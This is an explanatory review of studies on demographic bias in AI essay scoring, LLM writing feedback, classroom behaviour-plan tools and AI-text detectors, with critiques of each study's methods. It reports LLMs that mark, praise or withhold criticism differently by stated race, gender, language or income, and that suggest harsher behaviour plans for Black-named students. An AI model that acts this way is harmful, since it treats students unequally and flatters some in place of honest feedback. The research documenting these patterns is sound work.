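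Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned XLNet on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. It agreed with the human marks very well, with a kappa of 0.864. PERSUADE's own two raters had agreed with each other at 0.745. Kwako and Ormerod then compared groups at equal human marks:

| Comparison | Gap in machine marks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
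| Girls compared with boys | +0.06 |
| Black students compared with white students | −0.07 |
| Hispanic students compared with white students | −0.06 |
| Asian students compared with white students | +0.07 |
| Poorer students compared with others | −0.10 |
| English learners compared with others | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities compared with others | −0.07 |

Only the first two gaps were statistically significant. Both matched the direction of the gaps in the human marks, so Kwako and Ormerod concluded that the model slightly magnified existing differences. They added that the model could still be fairer than the human raters, since nobody knows how fair the raters were.

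Noise in the human marks could account for a gap of this size. In Badola and colleagues' figures, white students' marks are about half a standard deviation above Black students'. If the final human mark is as reliable as the average of two raters who agree at 0.745, a fair machine would still show a gap of roughly 0.07 between white and Black students with the same human mark. XLNet may still have been unfair, but the gap is only weak evidence of it.

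Badola and colleagues trained another model, DeBERTa, on 10,875 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 2,000 others. It scored every racial group slightly higher than the human raters had, by between 0.146 standard deviations for white students and 0.178 for a mixed category of other students. Its agreement with the human raters (kappa) was 0.84 for white students and about 0.81 for everyone else. The researchers attribute this difference to white students' larger share of the training essays, but their figures give that explanation limited support. The model was about equally accurate for Hispanic students, who wrote 28% of the training essays, and Asian students, who wrote 4%.

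### First language and the TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest test for bias by first language. It used TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays that candidates wrote in 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public version gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, not the raters' exact marks.

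Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight LLM from Google, on 480 TOEFL essays, then used it to mark different essays from TOEFL11 on a scale from 0 to 5. Gayed converted the marks to bands. These matched the human raters' bands for 78% of essays and were almost never more than one band away.

Within each band, though, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher marks than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones, and it affected which band an essay ended up in. The model moved up 52% of the European essays that human raters had put in the low band, but only 34% of the East Asian ones. Of the essays the raters had put in the high band, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

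The model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The number of fine-tuning essays from each group doesn't explain this difference, since Korean speakers had written 56 and Spanish speakers 52.

Gayed offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. The model may be biased, reacting to features of writing that come from a first language and that the scoring guide does not penalise. Or the bands may be too broad. A medium essay could have an exact mark anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, so if German speakers cluster near the top of that range and Japanese speakers near the bottom, different marks would be correct.

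The second explanation fits the figures better than the regional contrast suggests:

| First language | Essays that human raters put in the high band | Model's marks compared with the average for the band, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
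| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The languages rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers, who are not European, did well on both measures, and Italian speakers were in the middle. The model could be detecting real differences in quality that the bands do not show, or it could be overreacting to features that human raters penalise more mildly. The raters' exact marks, which ETS has not released, could show which explanation is right, as could a second human marking of a sample.

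Another study does point to something specific about German speakers. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on TOEFL11 essays and compared its marks for Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers with human marks. The model marked all four groups too high, German speakers most of all. But their test used essays from the same collection, so it may share the same weakness.

### A French exam with almost no measured bias

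Wilkens and colleagues studied the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), which people take for purposes such as French naturalisation or immigration to Canada. Two raters independently place each piece of writing on a six-level scale from A1, for beginners, to C2, and a third rater steps in if they differ by more than one level. The researchers trained eight versions of a scorer on 27,683 essays, whose writers together used more than 164 languages in daily life. Most versions combined a French language model with the older kind of counted features, such as errors and sentence depth.

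The scoring model showed no bias by gender, everyday language or type of task in the full set of essays. Some biases appeared among the 791 essays on which the two raters had differed by two levels, where everyday language was associated with up to 20% of the variation in the size of one version's errors. However, these biases appeared in only one of the ten training runs for a version, and they did not appear in a separate set of 961 essays, each marked by at least nine raters.

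This result may not contradict Gayed's, because the two studies set different tests. Wilkens and colleagues chose their essays to balance levels and everyday languages, whereas the language groups in TOEFL11 differ greatly in level. Balancing may have removed the differences in average quality that make a fair machine look biased. Also, every bias that Wilkens and colleagues reported accounted for at least 10% of the variation in errors. By a rough calculation, Gayed's language gaps account for about 8% of the variation in marks within a band, so a pattern of that size might not have counted as bias in the French study.

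The French scorer also made serious errors that group averages would miss. One candidate had typed "è" in place of "e" throughout, perhaps because of the keyboard or an eye condition that nobody had recorded at registration. A native speaker could read the essay easily, but the scorer could not score it properly. Human raters placed some other essays at B1 for their fluency and sentence structure, but the scorer placed them two levels lower, at A1, because of their many misspellings. Candidates with dyslexia could face the same problem, but the study did not test for bias by disability.

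France Éducation International, which runs the TCF, has since begun using an automated scorer alongside its human raters. Wilkens and colleagues say that human raters remain necessary, partly because the model cannot spot off-topic answers as they can. Human raters also need checking, because on the 961 carefully marked essays, two raters picked at random for each essay matched the agreed level 59% and 65% of the time, compared with 67% for the best version of the scorer.

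### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS tested GPT-4o, one of the LLMs behind ChatGPT at the time, on 13,121 essays from PERSUADE. They gave it the scoring guide that the human raters had used, but no marked examples or information about the writers. They later published *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024) on the same subject.

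FutureEd, which had access to an unpublished draft, reports that GPT-4o scored essays much lower than the human raters did, with an average of 2.8 out of 6 compared with 3.7. White, Black and Hispanic students all scored about 0.9 points lower with GPT-4o. Asian American students scored about 1.1 points lower, falling from 4.3 to 3.2, though they still had the highest average of any group. Johnson and Zhang considered the extra penalty fairly small but too large to ignore, and could not explain it.

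Barshay wondered whether the gap between groups arose because GPT-4o rarely gives high marks. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave only three. A table in The Hechinger Report shows 1,221 essays that human raters marked 5 and GPT-4o marked 3. If GPT-4o's marks rise by only 0.7 points for each extra point from a human rater, any group whose human average is 0.6 points above everyone else's will lose nearly 0.2 points more.

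GPT-4o's tendency to avoid high marks would account for most of the gap, but it should also mean that Black students, whose human marks tend to be lower, lose less than white students. In the reported figures, both groups lost about the same. A better test would compare Asian American students with others who had the same human mark, allowing for noise in the marks. Even if this tendency explains the whole gap, GPT-4o still treats Asian American students worse than human raters do, but the remedy would be different. Johnson and Zhang showed GPT-4o no graded essays, and a few examples of top-marked work might lead it to give more 6s.

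### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

A model might mark a group differently because it detects signs of the group in the writing. Kwako and Ormerod looked for such signs inside XLNet and found mostly weak ones. But on one topic, distance learning, they could tell English learners from other students quite reliably using only the information inside the model. They could not say whether the model used this information to set marks.

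*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, by Yang, Raković and colleagues at Monash University in Australia (2025), tested GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, GPT-4o predicted whether the writer was male or female, predicted whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and marked the essay using a scoring guide and three marked examples. It could answer "uncertain" for either prediction.

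GPT-4o guessed gender for only about 8% of essays and was right about 92% of the time when it did. It guessed first language for nearly every essay, with an average accuracy of 82%, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that it can partly recognise non-native writers. However, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate overall, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that rule only on essays about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

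GPT-4o's marking errors showed almost no pattern by gender. When it had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its marks were further from the human marks for non-native writers than for native writers, by an average of 0.21 points. When it had guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers.

The study cannot show that GPT-4o marks essays less accurately because it recognises the writer as non-native, since the guess and the mark came from separate sessions. The essays that GPT-4o correctly identified as non-native probably had the most unusual English, which may make them harder for anyone to mark. The overall result also depends heavily on the essays about distance learning, which two thirds of the non-native writers wrote. In the essays about compulsory extracurricular activities, errors were instead smaller for the non-native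 writers whom GPT-4o had identified.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also poor at guessing students' race from their essays. In the study by Badola and colleagues, each model read five essays by students from one of five racial categories, named the category and wrote new essays in the same style. The models named the right category for about a third of the usable essays, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing.

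### Changing the style or the identity

To find out what causes a difference in marks, researchers can change one thing about an essay and leave the rest alone. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the writing style. They wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions, then rewrote each answer in three ways, producing 180 new versions. One version had grammar errors, one was informal, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The informal answer to an algebra problem, for instance, began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

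Two LLMs, Llama 3.3 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, marked every version out of 10. Their instructions told them to judge content only and to ignore grammar, spelling, informal language and non-standard English. On the essay questions they lowered their marks anyway, by the following averages:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
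| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six reductions were statistically significant. Only one of the twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant, in which Qwen took 0.4 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the penalty grows as marking becomes more subjective. However, both models gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers, which left little room for a penalty to show.

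The experiment shows that telling an LLM to ignore style doesn't reliably work, but the content of the essays may have changed along with their style. In mathematics, x = 4 is the same answer in any style, but an argument can lose precision or force when rewritten in slang. Jadhav and colleagues used human reference marks that applied to each question, not to each version, so the marks cannot show whether a careful human rater would also have marked the informal essays lower. Many writing exams are partly meant to measure command of formal English, and in those exams a lower mark for informal English would be correct. The penalty is clearly unfair only when the school has decided that style should not count.

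Other experiments keep the text the same but change what the model is told about the writer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on LLMs in education, describes a study in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing with different profiles. The marks varied with cues about race, family income and type of schooling. They also depended on the order of the profiles in the conversation, which suggests that the model was comparing each student with earlier ones. In *Beyond the Score*, which covers 652 pieces of writing by adolescents, stating the writer's identity changed both the marks that three newer models gave and the reasons they gave for them.

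Teachers seldom tell a grading program a student's race, so hints about a student's background may matter more than explicit statements. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* used two pieces of mathematics homework with the same sums and the same mistakes. The family in one bought organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive grocery chain, and the family in the other bought rice at Dollar General, a discount store. Eight LLMs marked each piece 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the poorer-sounding student about 10 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points lower. Five models showed no difference, but several gave perfect marks to work in which two of the six answers were wrong, and equal marks from a model that misses every mistake are weak evidence of fairness. Because there was only one pair of assignments, the 30 repetitions show how consistently a model marked that pair, not how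 it would treat other work.

*EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) compares the effect of hints about a person's background with that of direct statements. Six LLMs marked 40 essays under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the essay. In the second, it also had an earlier conversation with one of 200 simulated people, based on real survey respondents, but no direct description of that person. In the third, it had a list of the same person's characteristics, such as age, gender, education and social position. Since the essays are the same in every condition, a difference between the first and third can only come from the stated characteristics. The second condition is closer to a real chat with an LLM that remembers its users, but it is harder to interpret because a conversation reveals a person's interests and manner of writing as well as their background.

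Researchers who test how a language model treats a demographic group usually pick one cue, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity, to represent the whole group. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) points out that a model may react to one cue and ignore another, so a test with a single cue is weak evidence of how the model would treat members of the group in general.

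### Why the results conflict

E-rater gave East Asian candidates higher marks than human raters did, while Gemma 3 marked them below the average for their band and GPT-4o penalised Asian American students. These results are compatible because the scorers worked differently and the groups differed. Many Asian American students grew up speaking English, whereas the TOEFL is a test for non-native speakers. FutureEd mentions another system, built on BERT for a 2021 competition, that gave Asian American students higher marks than human raters did on a reading comprehension test.

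LLMs also score essays very differently from one another. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five of them on three collections of essays. On American school essays marked from 1 to 6, one version of Llama 3.1 was on average 0.05 points harsher than human raters when given a full scoring guide, and 0.39 points harsher when given only the scale. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was 0.68 points harsher with the guide and 1.47 without it. For separate marks on several aspects of writing, a list of the aspects usually worked better than a full guide. A finding about one model with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to other models or instructions.

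Kucia and colleagues also found that LLMs tended to mark grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did, and that the gap was larger and more consistent than for qualities such as organisation. This could lead to unequal outcomes between groups even if the model is not sensitive to identity. If a model takes off twice as much as a human rater for each missing article, students whose first language has no articles will lose more marks than others. An experiment that changes only the stated identity would not detect this. Comparing groups' marks on real essays would reveal the gap, but could not show whether it came from grammar, identity or the overall quality of the writing.

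A school that wants to use an LLM for marking can check for the simpler faults itself. Kucia and colleagues estimate that a very small set of human-marked essays is often enough to detect that an LLM marks grammar too harshly, which the school can then correct by adjusting the marks. Differences between groups are harder to check, because a class may include only two or three students with a given first language, and the school can only compare the LLM's marks with those of the teachers who marked the sample.

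## AI feedback on essays when the student's identity is stated

Teachers also use LLMs to comment on essays. American school districts are piloting tools such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, which do this within seconds. Comments are harder to check for bias than marks because they have no scale. One student may get advice about spelling and another advice about the argument, and both may look reasonable, so a pattern shows only when someone compares the comments on hundreds of essays.

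### One essay, twelve descriptions

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) made such a comparison at Stanford University in *Marked Pedagogies*. They used 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE, the collection used in many of the marking studies. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars was not built by aliens. They asked four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3) to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on passages of each essay to help the student revise.

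Each model commented on every essay once without any information about the writer and 12 more times, each time with one extra sentence describing the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, white, female, male, motivated, unmotivated, above academic standards, below academic standards, an English language learner or learning disabled.

To find the words that distinguished one set of comments from another, the researchers calculated a log-odds ratio for each word:

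log-odds ratio = log(odds of the word in set A ÷ odds of the word in set B)

The odds are the number of times the word appears divided by the number of all other words. Dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error gives a z-score, which shows how easily chance could explain the difference. Suppose "grammar" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of comments for one description and 150 times in 100,000 for another. The log-odds ratio is 0.69 and z is about 7. A word that appears four times in one set and twice in the other has the same ratio, but its z-score is only 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

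Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times, had a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction and stood out for more than one model. They removed words about the essay topics, merged near-synonyms and listed the top 20 for each description.

### How the comments changed

The table gives some of the listed words. For each description, the last column shows the share of the feedback made up of the 20 words most typical of it, first when the model was given no description and then when it was given that description.

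| Description (compared with) | More common | Less common | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (white) | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic (white) | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, argument, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian (white) | respect, education, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
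| Female (male) | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data, claim | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| English learner (no description) | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, claim, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability (no description) | great, let's, easier, shorter | argument, reasoning, analysis, vague | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Low achievement (high achievement) | spelling, grammar, unclear, should | consider, strengthen, compelling, nuanced | 10.6% → 13.0% |
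| Unmotivated (motivated) | let's, great, love, interesting | nuanced, structure, academic, grammatical | 5.8% → 10.1% |

Students described as Black got more praise and more invitations to write about their own experience. GPT-3.5 suggested that one such student explain how community service could empower "young Black leaders". The comments for Hispanic students resembled those for English learners, with reminders about capital letters and standard spelling. GPT-4o advised a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" to show "self-respect and attention to detail". White students got more comments about claims and evidence than any of these groups.

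The models gave girls warmer and more personal comments, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" One comment from GPT-3.5 referred to "girls like us". For students with a learning disability, the models recommended shorter sentences and simpler wording. They gave unmotivated students cheerful feedback and motivated students more direct criticism.

Some of the patterns don't fit this summary. Tan and colleagues conclude that the feedback treated Black, Hispanic and Asian students and English learners as having limited English, but "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" were all less common in comments for Black students than for white students. Feedback for unmotivated students also used "why", "explain" and "convincing" more often than feedback for motivated students did, so it wasn't just praise in place of substance.

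The researchers chose words typical of each description, so the percentages in the table were bound to rise somewhat, and the size of the rise is more informative. Describing the student as Black nearly tripled the share of words from the Black list, but they still made up less than 3% of the feedback. Describing the student as white also raised their share, by about a third, so mentioning any race led to somewhat more of this language.

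The race and gender lists also depended on the essay topic. When the researchers analysed the two topics separately, the top words overlapped by only 24–38% for race and gender, compared with 63–72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation. The researchers found that many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. But at least one listed word may be an artefact, because "American" is on the list for Black students and the prompt contained "Black / African American".

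### Too much praise and too little criticism

Tan and colleagues report two harms to students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning disabled. Positive feedback bias means giving these students more praise than their work warrants, and feedback withholding bias means leaving out criticism they need to improve.

Psychologists first described these biases in people. *Study: Teachers Judge Work by Minority Students Less Critically* (Rebora, 2012) reports an experiment in which more than 100 teachers in the New York area commented on a poorly written essay. They gave more praise and less criticism when the name on it suggested a Black or Latino student. One explanation is that evaluators hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. LLMs have no such fear, but Tan told The Hechinger Report that they pick up the biases in human writing. The experiment did not test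 this explanation.

Counting words is also an imperfect way to detect withheld criticism. The log-odds ratio compares each word's share of the text, so if a model adds three sentences of praise without changing its criticism, "evidence" and "claim" will still become relatively less common. Counting the substantive criticisms in each set of comments would show whether students were getting fewer of them.

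No student read the comments, so the study cannot show whether they would have helped or harmed anyone's writing. Research on human feedback gives some reason for concern. In the experiments in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), seventh-grade students got critical comments from their teacher, and some also got a message that the teacher had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Students who got the message were more likely to revise their essays in one experiment and wrote better final drafts in another, and the effects were generally stronger for African American students than for white students. In earlier laboratory studies, putting praise before criticism had not improved African American students' responses. Yeager and colleagues warn that excessive praise can suggest low expectations.

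One objection to calling these differences bias is that good teachers adapt to their students. Many educators favour culturally responsive teaching, which draws on students' backgrounds to engage them. A teacher might sensibly give an English learner more help with verb tenses, or first encourage a student who has lost interest. In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026), Tan and colleagues accept that adapting may be better than ignoring who students are. But they reply that a teacher decides case by case, based on knowing the student, while the models apply the same pattern to everyone with the same label.

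The objection is much stronger for some labels than for others. Knowing that a student has a learning disability or lacks motivation can help a teacher decide how to help in ways that reading the essay cannot. Knowing a student's race is almost no use in working out what a draft needs, especially when the model has the draft. Even for English learners, the model can find the verb errors in the essay without the label, and the feedback with extra corrections had relatively less comment on argument and evidence.

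All four models date from 2024 or earlier. In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender*, Sparks (2026) notes that classroom tools commonly use models of this kind, but that the study left out the newest ones. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, because earlier research found similar stereotypes across several generations of models.

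### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including some newer ones, for gender bias. They used 600 student essays, 300 with male words and 300 with female words. In the first experiment, they swapped the gendered words, for example changing "he" to "she" or "cowboys" to "cowgirls". In the second, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

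They then converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the researchers measured the difference between two pieces of feedback as

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. They compared the average distance between two sets of feedback with the distances they got after shuffling the sets together 5,000 times. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

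| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All six models changed their feedback when male words became female, but not when female words became male. Du and colleagues see this as evidence of gender bias that current safeguards miss. However, the swapped words mostly describe people in the essay, and a boy can write about his mother. The first experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model treats girls who write essays. The second experiment tests this more directly, and three models showed no measurable difference in it.

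An embedding distance measures how much two texts differ, not which is better. Some of the gap between the feedback for John and Emily could arise just because it uses their names or mentions their schools. In one of the study's checks, GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same unaltered essays, and the average distance was 0.1610, almost the same as the 0.1612 after shuffling. This is puzzling because two sets of comments on one essay should be more alike than comments on essays about different topics. The measure may not have compared matching essays as intended. The effect sizes are best treated as rough estimates.

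Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B and, like Tan and colleagues, found a warmer and more personal tone towards girls. They report that boys got more optional suggestions ("you could") and girls more instructions ("avoid"), but the measured difference was slight. GPT-4o mini used 28.0 expressions that supported the student's autonomy per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The word lists in *Marked Pedagogies* show the opposite pattern, with "consider" and "may" more common in comments for girls.

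### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Some classroom tools also suggest plans for handling a disruptive student. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, assessed four AI teaching assistants and rated the category a moderate risk. It tested whether a student's name affected the plans from two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports a test using a prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. Testers ran the prompt 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students, half of them male and half female. The plans for Black students were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for Annie and "immediate"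 responses for Lakeesha. For Kareem, it gave brief advice about clear expectations and didn't mention positive reinforcement.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the results, though Google turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that generated such plans while it did more testing. The failure to reproduce the results is inconclusive, because the same prompt can produce a different plan each time and the samples were small. If a phrase appeared in 60% of the plans for one group and 40% for the other, 50 plans per group would be barely enough to rule out chance, so three quoted plans can illustrate a pattern but are too few to establish it.

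Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said in Prothero's *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025) that the behaviour plans for Black students had looked "pretty good" individually. He noticed the differences only when he compared the two groups of plans. Teachers are usually expected to check each plan before using it, but this would probably miss this kind of bias because a teacher who asks for one plan has nothing to compare it with. Common Sense Media advises against using AI for behaviour plans at all, partly because a good plan draws on information gathered over a long period.

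### How identity could reach a model

A teacher might include a student's name when asking for feedback, although MagicSchool tells users to leave names out. When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

The effect of names seems to vary by model. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs as tutors of a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B's teaching changed little when it was told about the student's background, but varied more when it was given only a name. GPT-5 mini was more sensitive to direct statements than to names. Across the five models, statements about first language and immigration generally made more difference than statements about gender or family income.

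Many learning platforms hold students' past achievement, language status and disabilities, and a feedback tool connected to one might include this information in its prompt without the teacher knowing. Phalen told Sparks that researchers do not know what information such tools can access. Achievement, language status and disability are also the descriptions that a school can most easily defend sharing, and they changed the feedback substantially in *Marked Pedagogies*.

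The writing itself can also give clues to the student's identity, as the marking studies found. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes research in which LLMs associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. Tan and colleagues found that some of the writers' real characteristics were related to the wording of the feedback, but these effects were often about a tenth the size of the effects of a stated description. Their main results are therefore weak evidence of how much feedback differs between groups when the student's identity isn't stated.

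Leaving out all information about students would remove most of these cues but also some useful ones. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends telling the tool about students' learning needs, yet a label such as "learning disability" alone shifted the comments towards simpler writing. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas whom Sparks interviewed, gives her AI writing coach a specific goal instead of a label. She might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should now aim for four or five.

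## Software that flags cheating: AI-text detectors and exam proctoring

Schools use two kinds of software to look for cheating. AI-text detectors estimate whether a piece of writing came from an LLM, and proctoring software monitors students by webcam while they take an exam at home. A flag from either can lead to a failing grade or a disciplinary hearing, so the main danger to an honest student is a false alarm.

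Detectors spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that more than 16,000 institutions used Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that had added AI detection in April 2023. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were twice as likely to report this as white or Latino teenagers.

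### How detectors score a text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. With n words and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the phrase's perplexity is 2.8. Replacing the last word with a rarer one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to 6.3.

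LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, and the simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. But people with a small English vocabulary also choose common words. Writing "a big problem" instead of "a thorny problem" lowers an essay's perplexity and makes it look slightly more machine-written. Mistakes raise perplexity, because a language model gives them low probability. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech had higher perplexity than essays by native speakers, probably because Czech has complicated word endings that learners often get wrong.

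Newer detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect texts by people and by LLMs, then fit a model to tell them apart. Some models use features such as grammar errors and word length, often along with perplexity. Others are language models fine-tuned directly on the texts.

Researchers disagree about how much trained detectors still depend on how predictable a text is. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely pick up the same signal as perplexity methods. Al Ali and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between perplexity and the scores of three trained or commercial detectors, at least for Czech.

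A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage that a student copied, but an LLM's essay usually has no close match anywhere. An AI-text detector therefore gives only a score, which leaves an accused student with nothing specific to rebut.

### The TOEFL essays of 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity.

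The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The fall is the stronger evidence, since using an LLM should have made the essays more likely to be flagged. The rise is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake.

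The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two sets of essays also differed in more than the writers' first language. One set came from candidates for an English test, and the other from 13- and 14-year-olds writing on different topics.

### Studies that found little or no gap

ETS, which runs the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers in the best of its own detectors. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) describes the 2024 study, by Jiang and colleagues, which used 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT. The detector was nearly 100% accurate.

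That detector used perplexity as one of its inputs, so perplexity does not have to produce a gap. Its developers had trained it on essays by the same kind of candidates it would later check. It could also combine perplexity with other features. For example, predictable wording may point to a language learner if the essay has several grammar errors, and to an LLM if it has none.

Zu and colleagues tested eight more detectors on 1,000 human essays from an English proficiency test. The fine-tuned detectors wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.9% of the essays, and those using counted features wrongly flagged 1.4% to 4.1%. The researchers did not compare groups of candidates.

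*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), also from ETS, uses the GRE findings to argue against banning detectors, comparing a ban to outlawing cars because of accidents. But Hao accepts that detection is easier on standardised tests, because the tasks are fixed and developers have thousands of genuine answers to learn from. A teacher checking homework with a commercial detector has neither advantage.

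Some commercial detectors have also done well on ordinary writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two of them on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT was in use, each with at least five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged one or more essays for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. With so few flags, a modest gap could go unnoticed, and applicants to a competitive graduate programme probably write better English than most language learners.

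Turnitin reports that its own detector shows no significant bias against non-native writers on texts of at least 300 words. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin did find a significant gap on shorter texts, which are harder for any detector because they contain less evidence.

### Why the findings differ

False alarm rates vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The false alarm rate was 0% for one detector, 25% for another and 100% for a third. After professional editors who were native speakers corrected the manuscripts, the rate fell from 17% to 8% for a detector called MAGE but rose from 20% to 27% for one called LastDE+. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and none were by native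 speakers, so the study had no comparison group.

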